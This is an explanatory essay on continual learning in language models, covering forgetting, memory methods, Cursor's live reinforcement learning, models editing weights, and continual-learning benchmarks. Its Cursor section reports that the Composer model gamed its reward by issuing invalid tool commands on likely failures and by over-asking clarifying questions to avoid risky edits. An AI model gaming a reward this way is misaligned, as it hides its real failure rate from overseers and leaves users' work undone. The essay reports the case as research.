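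With REINFORCE++, keeping each conversation in the replay buffer for more updates improved performance up to 25 updates, but at 50 training became unstable. The saved attempts came from an older version of the model and no longer resembled what the current one would do. Training with self-distillation remained stable at 50 updates.

All five batches came from the same benchmark, so the last column shows only whether the model kept its defence against earlier attacks as it encountered new ones. A model could score zero for forgetting on this test and still have lost an unrelated ability, such as understanding French.

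### Lampinen's case that scale has reduced the problem

Lampinen thinks continual learning researchers spent years on what turned out to be the wrong problems. They traditionally trained small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep, on long sequences of tasks. Language models go through several stages of training on very different data and can still do what they learned in each. He argues that this way of building models would not work if each stage did catastrophic damage to the one before.

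Lampinen's explanation is mainly scale. Researchers have found that wider networks forget less on sequences of image tasks, partly because the updates for different tasks are closer to perpendicular. The two-weight example suggests why, since directions in two dimensions usually overlap substantially. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.01, and at that overlap a lesson on B would lower A's output by a ten-thousandth. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and does so more in larger models. Lampinen mentions a little-known 1993 paper that found that pretraining on related tasks reduced interference in later learning. He also credits ordinary parts of training, such as midtraining, which makes the change from one kind of data to the next less abrupt.

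Some forgetting is also less complete than it looks. Several studies found that a network that fails an old task often still has the relevant information in its earlier layers, and that most of the interference occurs near the output. Retraining the output layers can then restore the ability fairly easily, though users go without it until that is done.

The findings on scale aren't all consistent. Luo and colleagues (2025), cited by Fallah and colleagues, found that larger language models forgot more as they learned a series of new tasks. Some of the disagreement may arise because larger models start with higher scores, so their scores can drop further.

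The success of the standard pipeline is good evidence that a large network can absorb several very different kinds of training, but weaker evidence that it can keep learning after release. In the pipeline, developers choose the data and the order, test the result, and can go back to a saved copy if a stage goes wrong. They also run each stage only a few times. An assistant that trained every night would go through hundreds of updates a year, on whatever its users happened to do, and forgetting too slight to notice on any one night could add up.

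Lampinen says that scale has not eliminated interference, but he is more concerned that language models do not learn an entirely new field as efficiently as their training on a huge number of tasks might lead one to expect. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and it may also improve her understanding of the earlier ones. This transfer depends on the same overlap that causes forgetting. If B's correct answer had been 0.8 instead of 0, the two-weight model would have learned B by learning A. Keeping every lesson in separate weights prevents forgetting but also prevents this transfer, a drawback that Chen and colleagues also identify in methods that isolate tasks in their own modules.

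Lampinen sees two ways forward. Combining existing techniques may be enough, with a system writing notes, retrieving them when needed and later distilling them into the weights. The main obstacles would then be practical, such as the expense of updating the weights often or separately for each user. Alternatively, researchers may have to remove the sharp division between the context window and the weights. He points out that human memory has no such division, because connections between brain cells change over every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

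### Deciding what to learn

Even without forgetting, a developer would still have to turn a day's conversations into training examples, and most conversations don't show whether the assistant did well. If the press officer accepts Monday's draft without comment, the draft may have been good, or she may have been ten minutes from her deadline and fixed it herself in another program. Training the model to predict everything in its records would make it more likely to repeat its mistakes as well as its successes.

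Experiments often avoid this difficulty because a program marks every answer. In CLaaS, a verifier checked each reply against the rules. Even with a verifier, learning during real use is harder than learning in an experiment, because most situations occur only once. GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning method, makes several attempts at the same task and favours those that score above the group's average, but the press officer won't request and grade several versions of the same announcement. Fallah and colleagues therefore used only methods that can learn from a single attempt. PPO, for example, trains a second network to estimate what score to expect, and judges the attempt against that estimate.

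SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues built at MIT, updates a low-rank adapter after a model reads a new text, using training material the model writes itself. According to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, the model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it, sometimes including settings for the training. The system trains the model on the notes, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. Notes that raise the score become examples of good notes, and further training on them makes the model better at writing notes.

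SEAL uses notes because training on raw text works poorly. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, answered about 33% of the questions correctly before it had studied the passages, and training on the passages themselves barely raised that score. But SEAL still needs someone to supply the questions, and it must do a small training run to test each set of notes. It also doesn't prevent forgetting. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that SEAL's developers found that repeated self-edits considerably reduced performance on earlier tasks.

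Doc-to-LoRA lets a model learn from a document without a new training run. Its developers first train a hypernetwork, a second network that converts documents into adapters for the main model. One pass through the hypernetwork then produces an adapter in less than a second, according to Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA*. The company reports near-perfect accuracy at finding a planted fact in documents five times as long as the main model's context window. This test measures recall, and a model can pass it without being able to reason from what it has read. It also doesn't show which documents are worth converting, or what happens when an agent has accumulated a thousand adapters.

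Test-time training updates the weights while the model reads. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes one version, TTT-E2E, in which the model divides a long input into chunks. After each chunk, it measures how well it predicted the text and adjusts the fully connected layers in the last quarter of the network before reading on. The text itself supplies the correct next word, so the method needs no human labels. Processing a given amount of new text takes the same time however much the model has already read. But the method is designed to handle long inputs, so the model returns to its original weights before starting the next one. Learning to predict a conversation is also a different goal from learning to do better in the next one.

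Nested Learning, an approach from Behrouz and Mirrokni at Google, would update different parts of a network at different rates. Some blocks of weights would change frequently as text comes in, others less often, and the slowest very rarely, giving the network a range of memories between the context window and the fixed weights. Their experimental model, Hope, also learns how to modify its own update rule. The approach is close to Lampinen's suggestion of removing the division, but it requires a new kind of network, so a developer can't simply add it to a model already on sale.

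### Cursor's five-hour updates

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has trained its commercial coding model, Composer, on users' behaviour while they were using it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, published by Cursor in March 2026) describes the procedure. Cursor had already used the technique on Tab, its autocomplete feature.

Cursor's software collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. The training program then updates all the weights, and Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench. If the new version isn't significantly worse on any of them, Cursor releases it to users. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. This speed helps the model learn because nearly all the data comes from the version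 being trained or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is still noisy and needs large batches.

Developers can build a convincing copy of a programmer's computer for a model to practise on, but the programmer is much harder to simulate, so Cursor uses real customers. Code also provides a better signal than most office work. If the user keeps the model's edit, it was probably useful, and if she sends an annoyed message, it probably wasn't. Composer usually gets this feedback within an hour.

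In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and the figures are Cursor's own, without margins of error. They show that a company can update a model's weights many times from live use and still have a working product, but not how far the gains would add up over a year. The tests before each release can catch only the kinds of forgetting somebody thought to test for.

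Composer also learned two bad habits from the rewards. Cursor at first threw out any example in which the model had issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. Without a change to the reward, it would have edited less and less.

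Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, since real users have work to finish and will object. That seems right about broken commands. But Cursor caught the excessive questions through its own monitoring, and users may put up with polite questions for a long time.

Every user receives the same updated model, so Composer learns the preferences of programmers in general rather than those of a particular firm. The company says it is exploring versions for particular organisations. It also expects agents to work for hours without supervision, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, since users would be judging finished work.

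### Models that edit weights directly

All the methods described so far use training to calculate the new weights, or to build the network that produces them. In November 2026, two groups reported that a language model could instead determine the changes by inspecting a network and writing code to alter it.

Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 800 million weights. The small model tended to repeat itself on mathematics problems until it ran out of space. In an initial test, 85 of 96 answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. Astra could run the model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds but could not use gradients, the calculation that ordinary training relies on. It traced the repetition to a signal from layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 weights, or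 0.016% of the total, to weaken that signal. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business site Инк.

The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, while the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. These gains are very large for such a small change, probably because the small model could already solve many of the problems but kept failing to finish. When the researchers tried the same method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, its score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause for Astra to remove.

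The edited models were also thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, told the newspaper that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on accounts of people doing similar experiments.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that The Rio Times covered. A group led from the University of Illinois had Qwen3.5-27B edit its own weights, with a limited number of runs to test the edits. The problem was again that the model failed to stop. In one session with a 4,096-token limit, 80.5% of its answers were cut off at the limit, but 96% of those it finished were correct.

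In that session the model compared its internal activity on 20 answers that finished and 20 that did not, and found a direction u that separated them. It then replaced two weight matrices in layer 8 with

W − 0.05 uuᵀW

which removes 5% of whatever those matrices write along u. This edit raised accuracy on new problems by 1.1 points. The best edit, which raised it by 6.6, came from a later session and was cruder. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, a setting that affects how quickly those layers' running record of the text fades.

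Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose without ever falling over eight consecutive sessions. But the model withdrew its edit in five of them, and each of the other three edits replaced the one before without building on it. Three edits of different quality would appear in rising order by chance one time in six. Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight version made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion versions added random noise to their weights. The 9-billion version submitted its edit, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero.

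The group also tested whether the 27-billion-parameter model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with noise 200 times as strong as the normal variation in its weights, and the copy then solved no problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found a weight 1,397 times the size of the matrix's median and capped the extreme values in that matrix and 19 others. The copy's score recovered to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. It would have reached 55.0% if the model had changed only the damaged matrix, so the changes to the other 19 lowered the score. The repair also raised accuracy across six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had not used image tasks to find it.

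This kind of damage is unusually easy to find, because a weight a thousand times too large stands out. Forgetting is harder to see because the weights it leaves can look ordinary. After training on B, the two-weight model has weights of 0.36 and −0.48, and without an example of A, nobody could tell from those numbers that the model had forgotten anything.

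## How much current systems gain from experience

An agent that has saved notes or changed its weights has not necessarily improved, and most tests of language models can't detect improvement because the tester clears the agent's memory before every question. In the talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) compares this to a person starting every task in life from scratch. A model that scores 80% on such a test might reach 95% with practice, or it might not improve.

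A test of whether a model learns from experience needs tasks that share something the model can't know in advance, such as one company's odd names for the columns in its database. Existing benchmarks don't meet this requirement, even when the model answers the questions in a row with its memory intact, because benchmark designers choose questions that are independent of one another. A perfect learner would still get little from one competition problem that helped with the next.

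### What to measure

Suppose the press officer's assistant learns to write press releases, then speeches, then the annual report. After each stage, a tester gives it 100 questions on each kind of work. These scores are invented:

| Last stage completed | Press releases | Speeches | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Press releases | 70 | 42 | 36 |
| Speeches | 62 | 75 | 45 |
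| Annual report | 55 | 71 | 80 |

The assistant's score on press releases rises by 30 points during the first stage. If this took ten corrections, the assistant gained three points per correction, which is a simple measure of its sample efficiency.

Retention compares the last row with each task's score just after the assistant learned it. Press releases fell from 70 to 55 and speeches from 75 to 71, an average change of −9.5 points, which researchers call backward transfer. Forward transfer is the benefit to tasks the assistant has not practised yet. Its score on speeches rose from 30 to 42 before it had worked on any, and its score on the annual report rose from 35 to 45, an average of +11. If Rᵢⱼ is the score on task j after stage i, and K is the number of tasks, the two formulas are

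backward transfer = (1/(K−1)) Σₖ₌₁ᴷ⁻¹ (R_Kₖ − Rₖₖ)

forward transfer = (1/(K−1)) Σₖ₌₂ᴷ (Rₖ₋₁,ₖ − R₀ₖ)

Testers need to score changed and unchanged facts separately. Suppose ten of the press release questions depend on the chief executive's name, and the company appoints a new one just before the last stage. Before the change, the assistant answered nine of these correctly, along with 53 of the other 90. Afterward it gives the new name eight times and the old one twice, and still gets 53 of the others right. Its score falls from 62 to 55 with the old answer key, as in the table, but only to 61 with an updated key. Most of the apparent forgetting in the last stage was the assistant learning the new name.

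### Six tasks with and without memory

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure gain by running each system through the same tasks twice. In one run it keeps whatever it has accumulated, and in the other they reset it before each task. The difference between the two scores shows what experience contributed, even if some tasks are harder than others. Since different kinds of task have different scoring scales, they divide the difference by the room for improvement:

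normalised gain = (r̄_with − r̄_without) / (r_max − r̄_without)

Here r̄ is the average score with or without memory, and r_max is the highest possible score. A system that averages 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has achieved 25% of the possible improvement.

In one of the six sequences, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon reviews with deliberately obscure conventions. A column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong. The other sequences cover a software codebase, radio signals, disease studies, sales forecasts and poker against opponents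 with exploitable habits. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

These are some of the results, averaged over the six sequences, with 95% confidence intervals:

| How the system remembers | Model | Normalised gain (%) | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
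| Claude Code, which compresses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0, which retrieves saved memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Full history in the context window | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| ACE, which keeps a list of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
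| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |

The best system captured about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. The results for ACE and the notepad support this, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as keeping the full history did, at the same cost. The sequences were also fairly short, which favours keeping the whole history. Asawa concedes in the talk that longer ones might have strained the context window more.

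Gains varied widely around the average. The top system clearly learned from experience in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but gained very little in the codebase, poker or disease studies. The radio task has 90 scans, and transmitters go silent for long periods, so an agent scores well if it keeps reporting channels it saw earlier. A simple list of past channels would probably be enough to earn much of that score, so the task tests memory more than skill.

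In one sales run, the agent lost something it had learned. It found that its forecast was too high and lowered it, then found that the new one was too low and went back to roughly the original instead of trying something in between. In a disease study, an agent with a notepad failed to take in new information because it wrongly decided that some definitions belonged to a different study and ignored them.

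To separate these two kinds of failure, Asawa and colleagues looked at the first task after each change in the environment, before the agent could learn about the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on these tasks. Most of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

These models were from the first months of 2026, and later ones may do better. But greater general ability doesn't guarantee a larger gain. Opus 4.7 was newer than Sonnet 4.6 and cost more to run, but gained less from its history. None of the systems in this first round updated its weights.

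### Eight methods in a changing world

Harrington and colleagues ran the same tests on methods that change a model's weights and methods that don't. They describe the changes a deployed model meets along two axes, space and time. A change in space means the model moves to a new domain, such as from finance to biology. A change over time means the task stays the same while the world changes, through a slow trend, a sudden change in a fact, or the agent's own earlier actions. With a slow trend, a learner should keep whatever holds from year to year and ignore the noise. When a fact changes, it should replace its belief about that fact and leave its other beliefs alone.

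In the main comparison, every method started from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and went through the stages in the same fixed order. Between stages, a method could change the instructions, the weights or a stored cache, within a fixed computing budget. Each method was then tested on every stage, producing a table like the one for the press officer's assistant.

GEPA and ACE rewrite the model's instructions. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and SDFT adds distillation from the model saved after the previous stage. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, and SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers that the model wrote itself. (This SDPO is different from the method of the same name that did well in CLaaS.) Cartridges compresses what the model reads into a cache, and In-place TTT compresses it into temporary weight changes.

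For new domains, the model trained on software tool use, then company finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved finance performance by almost 40% during the finance stage but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. ACE showed a similar pattern. Only SDFT finished at or above the untrained model on all three tasks. Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or declined, even though their training at each stage included material from earlier stages.

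Some of GEPA's collapse may have been due to answer format. A finance answer had to be in a box and a biology answer between tags, and the wrong format scored zero. Instructions rewritten for biology could therefore ruin a model's finance score even if it was still able to do the calculation. Users would notice the failure, but a small change to the instructions might fix it.

The test of changed facts used four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. At each of three stages, the methods learned from 500 facts that had changed since the previous copy or from the articles that contained them. The researchers then tested the model on 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones, scoring it from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24 by the last stage, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA had an advantage because it chose its instructions by their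 scores on validation questions that included changed facts. SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 percentage points above the untrained model on changed facts, with a best gain of 6.2 points, and did not lose stable facts as it learned.

The researchers call the failure to give up an old fact "catastrophic memorizing". But many Wikipedia edits change only the format or order of a list, so they made a version of the test, TempWiki-Easy, that kept only meaningful changes and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. On this version, most of the damage to stable facts disappeared, and SDFT's score on them stayed level with the untrained model's. SDFT still didn't learn the new facts. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 on changed facts by the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

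The cleaner test supports the conclusion that SDFT is slow to replace facts, but not that it corrupts other facts. It also weakens the abstract's broader claim about distillation, because the paper classes SDPO as a distillation method and SDPO did learn some new facts. No method came close to learning most of them. The weight-training methods trained on each fact once, over about 16 updates per stage, so longer training might give a different result. None of the eight methods looks facts up in a database, though a product would probably do that for a fact like the name of a city's new mayor.

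In the test of slow change, the model read companies' annual filings from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The untrained model was right about half the time. SDFT's accuracy on future years climbed to about 62%, while Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58% on both past and future years. ACE did better on past years than on future ones. GRPO got worse on both, probably because share prices are so noisy that training often rewarded bad reasoning. The 62% figure has a standard error of about seven points because, by the end of the sequence, only one future year was left, with 50 test filings.

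The last test used chains of actions in web applications. In Gmail, for example, the agent creates a label, renames it and applies it to an email, and a program checks each step. Using lessons from earlier chains, ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model's rate from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains and to 6.7% on ten-step chains. But the smaller model trained on successful attempts by larger models, so its improvement came from a better agent's experience rather than its own.

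Harrington and colleagues say their results should not be read as a ranking, since nearly all come from one small model. The results still give a good reason to distrust any single score for continual learning. GRPO was among the better methods for replacing facts but among the worse ones for predicting share prices, and a company might give the same assistant both jobs.

### Twelve hours on one task

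*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study, examines how agents improve within a single long task. Its 134 tasks include scientific problems, software engineering, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, and took human experts an average of 57.2 hours. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours, running its own tests and submitting versions to a judge, which returns feedback without revealing the hidden test cases. The study analyses about 38,000 hours of this work.

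Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an average score of 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. It gained only 0.4 points in the last two hours. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest of the five models in the main comparison, went from 23.3 at two hours to 31.0 at twelve. Zhu and colleagues found that each model's average score closely followed a curve they call log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

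S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of S_max, and β is how steeply it rises. If S_max is 60, t_mid is one hour and β is 1, each point takes longer to gain than the last, and an agent would score 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 50 after five and 55 after eleven.

Zhu and colleagues derive the curve from a model in which a task consists of many small units of score, and each unit the agent unlocks helps it unlock related ones. If x is the share already unlocked, then

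dx/d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and it slows again near the end because little is left to find. The equation uses the logarithm of time because the researchers assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount the agent has to search.

The curve fits extremely well, with an average R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. A close fit is partly to be expected, because the curve tracks each agent's best score so far, which can't fall, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points compared with 0.390, so the fit is only weak evidence for the theory behind this one. The curve is still useful for prediction. When fitted to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the average scores for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below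 one point.

A rising best score could also be luck, because an agent that makes more attempts has more chances to find a good answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks by comparing 12 hours of continuous work by Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the separate attempts scored 36.1. This is the study's strongest evidence that agents use their experience, but it also shows that an agent with six attempts could achieve most of the score without accumulated experience.

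In a run that reconstructed a gravitational-wave signal, GPT-5.5 used the judge's feedback to find and work on the weakest component of its solution. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, only 27 of which improved it by at least a tenth of a point. A longer context window also helped Opus 4.8, which scored 4.4 points higher on 42 tasks after 12 hours with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one, although both versions could keep notes in files.

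Newer models improve faster while working on a task. On 18 tasks where models scored similarly on their first attempt, the average gain over two hours grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the speed of improvement doubles about every three months. The similar starting scores make it less likely that newer models just knew more of the answers. But a better programmer also fixes bugs faster, so the trend reflects general skill as well as learning.

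These experiments don't show whether the improvement lasts beyond the run. The model's weights stay the same, and each new trial begins without the previous one's history. Somebody could keep the agent's files, but they might contain only the finished analysis and nothing that would help with another signal. Researchers could test this by giving a new agent those files and a second gravitational-wave task, then comparing it with an agent that does the same task without the files.

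### Months in one job

The longest EdgeBench runs lasted 72 hours, and Asawa's sequences have only tens of tasks. Harrington and colleagues' filings cover six years, but each year's training took no more than an hour. None of these tests follows an agent through several months in one job, the situation Patel complained about.

These tests are shorter than a job, and they usually provide a score or other useful feedback soon after each attempt. On the job, the press officer might learn only weeks later that journalists found a draft confusing. By then the assistant would have written dozens more, and it would have to work out which habit caused the problem. Outdated notes and slight forgetting would also have more time to build up.

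In *Machine Studying*, Li, Battle and Khattab define machine studying as work that an agent does on itself, using a collection of documents and no preview of later tasks, in order to make fewer mistakes or answer faster. This is much like a new employee reading whatever is available before knowing what the first assignment will be. In their first test, agents have to teach themselves a large software library from its internal code, and they may change their weights, their context or the program around the model. This kind of preparation matters because a company has its documents long before most of the questions about them come up.

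Asawa's method could in principle be extended to a whole job. A company could give two copies of an assistant the same work for six months and erase one copy's memory every night. The difference in the quality of their work would show how much the copy that kept its memory had gained from experience, and separate tests could check for lost abilities and outdated facts. But somebody would have to judge both copies' work throughout, and Asawa and colleagues already cite cost, running time and the difficulty of checking tasks as reasons for keeping their sequences short. The result might also arrive too late to be much use. A six-month trial of Claude Opus 4.8 that began at its release in May 2026 would have ended in late November, when people were already using Opus 5.5.

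## Why a model that stops learning may need broad training data

Current AI systems improve only modestly with experience, so an assistant needs most of its skills before it is deployed. Its developer can't know which skills a particular user will need. A press officer might use the assistant to write announcements for most of the year, then need it to check a caption in Portuguese or fill in a form for the stock exchange.

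### The coverage argument

The case for broad training has three steps:

1. Work contains a very large number of different tasks, and most of them are rare.
2. A frozen model can do a task only if its training covered that task, if skill transfers from something else the training covered, or if the model can work out what to do from information that fits in its context window.
3. So the less a model can learn after release, the more its developer must put in beforehand.

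Step 2 mostly just lists the possibilities, counting notes and retrieved documents as context. People who disagree about the conclusion mostly differ on how much of what a model needs can come from transfer and context. If little can, the developer has to cover rare tasks one by one, but if a lot can, training on a fairly small number of tasks could prepare a model for many others.

The argument applies mainly to skills. Pretraining on the web already gives a model broad knowledge of language and facts, but the web contains far less about how people get work done on a computer. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi quotes Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for models, as saying that free internet text was enough for language but not for reliable agents.

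### A million types of task

An invented example shows how much rare tasks can matter. Suppose work consists of a million types of task, and each type's frequency is proportional to 1/rank. The commonest type then comes up twice as often as the second commonest and a thousand times as often as the thousandth. Training on the commonest n types covers this share of the work:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000)

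For n = 1,000 the two sums are about 7.49 and 14.39, which gives 52%.

| Types in training | Share of work covered | Chance that ten tasks in a row are all covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 17% |

Training on ten times as many task types adds only 16 percentage points to the share of work the model can do. The last column is that share raised to the tenth power, which is correct only if the ten tasks are independent. A model that can do 84% of tasks will usually meet at least one unfamiliar task in a run of ten. To complete half of these runs, it would need training on about 380,000 task types.

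The frequencies of English words roughly follow the 1/rank pattern, but those of tasks may not. Tasks within one job are also related. Someone who files expenses this month will probably do it again next month, so long runs of familiar tasks should be more common than the table implies. Zvi thinks rare tasks matter very little in at least some work. For an agent that prepares tax returns, he estimated that more than 99% of the subtasks come up fairly often and present no real difficulty. At exactly 99%, ten subtasks in a row would all be familiar about 90% of the time, but a hundred in a row only 37%. Zvi expects the agent to ask the taxpayer about an unfamiliar subtask, as a human accountant would, so such a subtask need not ruin the return.

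### Expert systems and expert data

Developers pay people to demonstrate skills that the web doesn't teach. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared this with expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s. Programmers built these systems by interviewing specialists and writing rules such as "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this disease". The systems could do well on cases their rules covered, but each new kind of case needed another rule. Today doctors and people with PhDs write questions, answers and the reasoning that connects them, and developers train models to imitate the reasoning. Developers also use close copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, along with records of people using them.

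Millidge took the need for such broad training data as a sign that models lack the core learning ability that a true general intelligence must have, so he came to expect one slightly later than before. He thought that covering every human skill by hand would take a very long time and cost far too much, though he said he was writing from experience and had no detailed evidence. His comparison with hand-written rules fits the labour better than the resulting model, because a rule applies only when its conditions hold, while a network trained on examples can usually handle some similar cases too. The next section covers experiments on how many it can handle.

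His main claim was that better data explains much of the progress that forecasters credit to better algorithms. Qwen3, for example, has almost the same design as the much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He suggested testing this by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation. Patel ran this test on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

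This supports the claim about data, but it isn't evidence that broad data helps. Most of the collections were selected from the same crawl of the web, and the experiment didn't test expert-written material. Models trained on the Pile, a deliberately varied collection that includes medical papers, patents and legal opinions, scored much lower than models trained on an older collection of web pages linked from Reddit. Patel suggests that little of this variety helped on the benchmark, which consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary web English. A benchmark with no questions about patents doesn't measure what a model learned from reading them. He also suspects that careful selection matters less for large models because they have enough spare capacity to learn almost anything useful.

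### What developers are buying

Much of the recent spending goes to RL environments, which are constructed tasks with tools and a scorer. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describe one that copies a Bloomberg terminal. The model has to find five-year growth rates for a list of companies, and a program checks its figures.

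The first environments were for mathematics and code, but office work has become a major area of growth, with tasks such as filing expense reports, building pivot tables and updating customer records. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. If practice in mathematics and code taught a model to file expenses, developers would have less reason to pay for expense-report environments. Developers may also want these environments simply because customers will pay for a model that does office work reliably.

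A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Each task for the model to perform in the copy usually costs $200 to $2,000. Mechanize estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on compute per task during training.

Paying for an environment doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the skill. A model learns little from tasks it always fails, so several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 tries. Many copied websites have too many bugs to be useful. The interviewees also had more trouble managing experts and checking their work than finding them.

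In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The older data companies were already large. Surge had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025), and SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* puts Scale AI's revenue that year above $1.4 billion.

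Demand for training data continued to grow in 2026. Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to train and evaluate models, took in $614 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors (茄子, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, 2026, citing The Information). In July it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments for AI agents (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). On 10 November it announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026). It also plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese developers as customers (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand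 for AI Training Data Grows*).

These sums are still small next to the cost of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Mercor's revenue from all its customers in the same months was about a tenth of that.

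The prices also allow a rough estimate of the cost of covering the million types in the invented example. If each type needed one environment at $20,000, the most common 100,000 would cost $2 billion. The other 900,000 would cost $18 billion and add only the last 16% of the work. That $18 billion would bring a poor return, but it is close to the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI's research computing was projected to cost in 2026, so a rich company could conceivably pay it. The estimate could be far too high, because one copied program can support hundreds of tasks, or far too low, because each type might need many practice tasks.

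### Patel's dilemma

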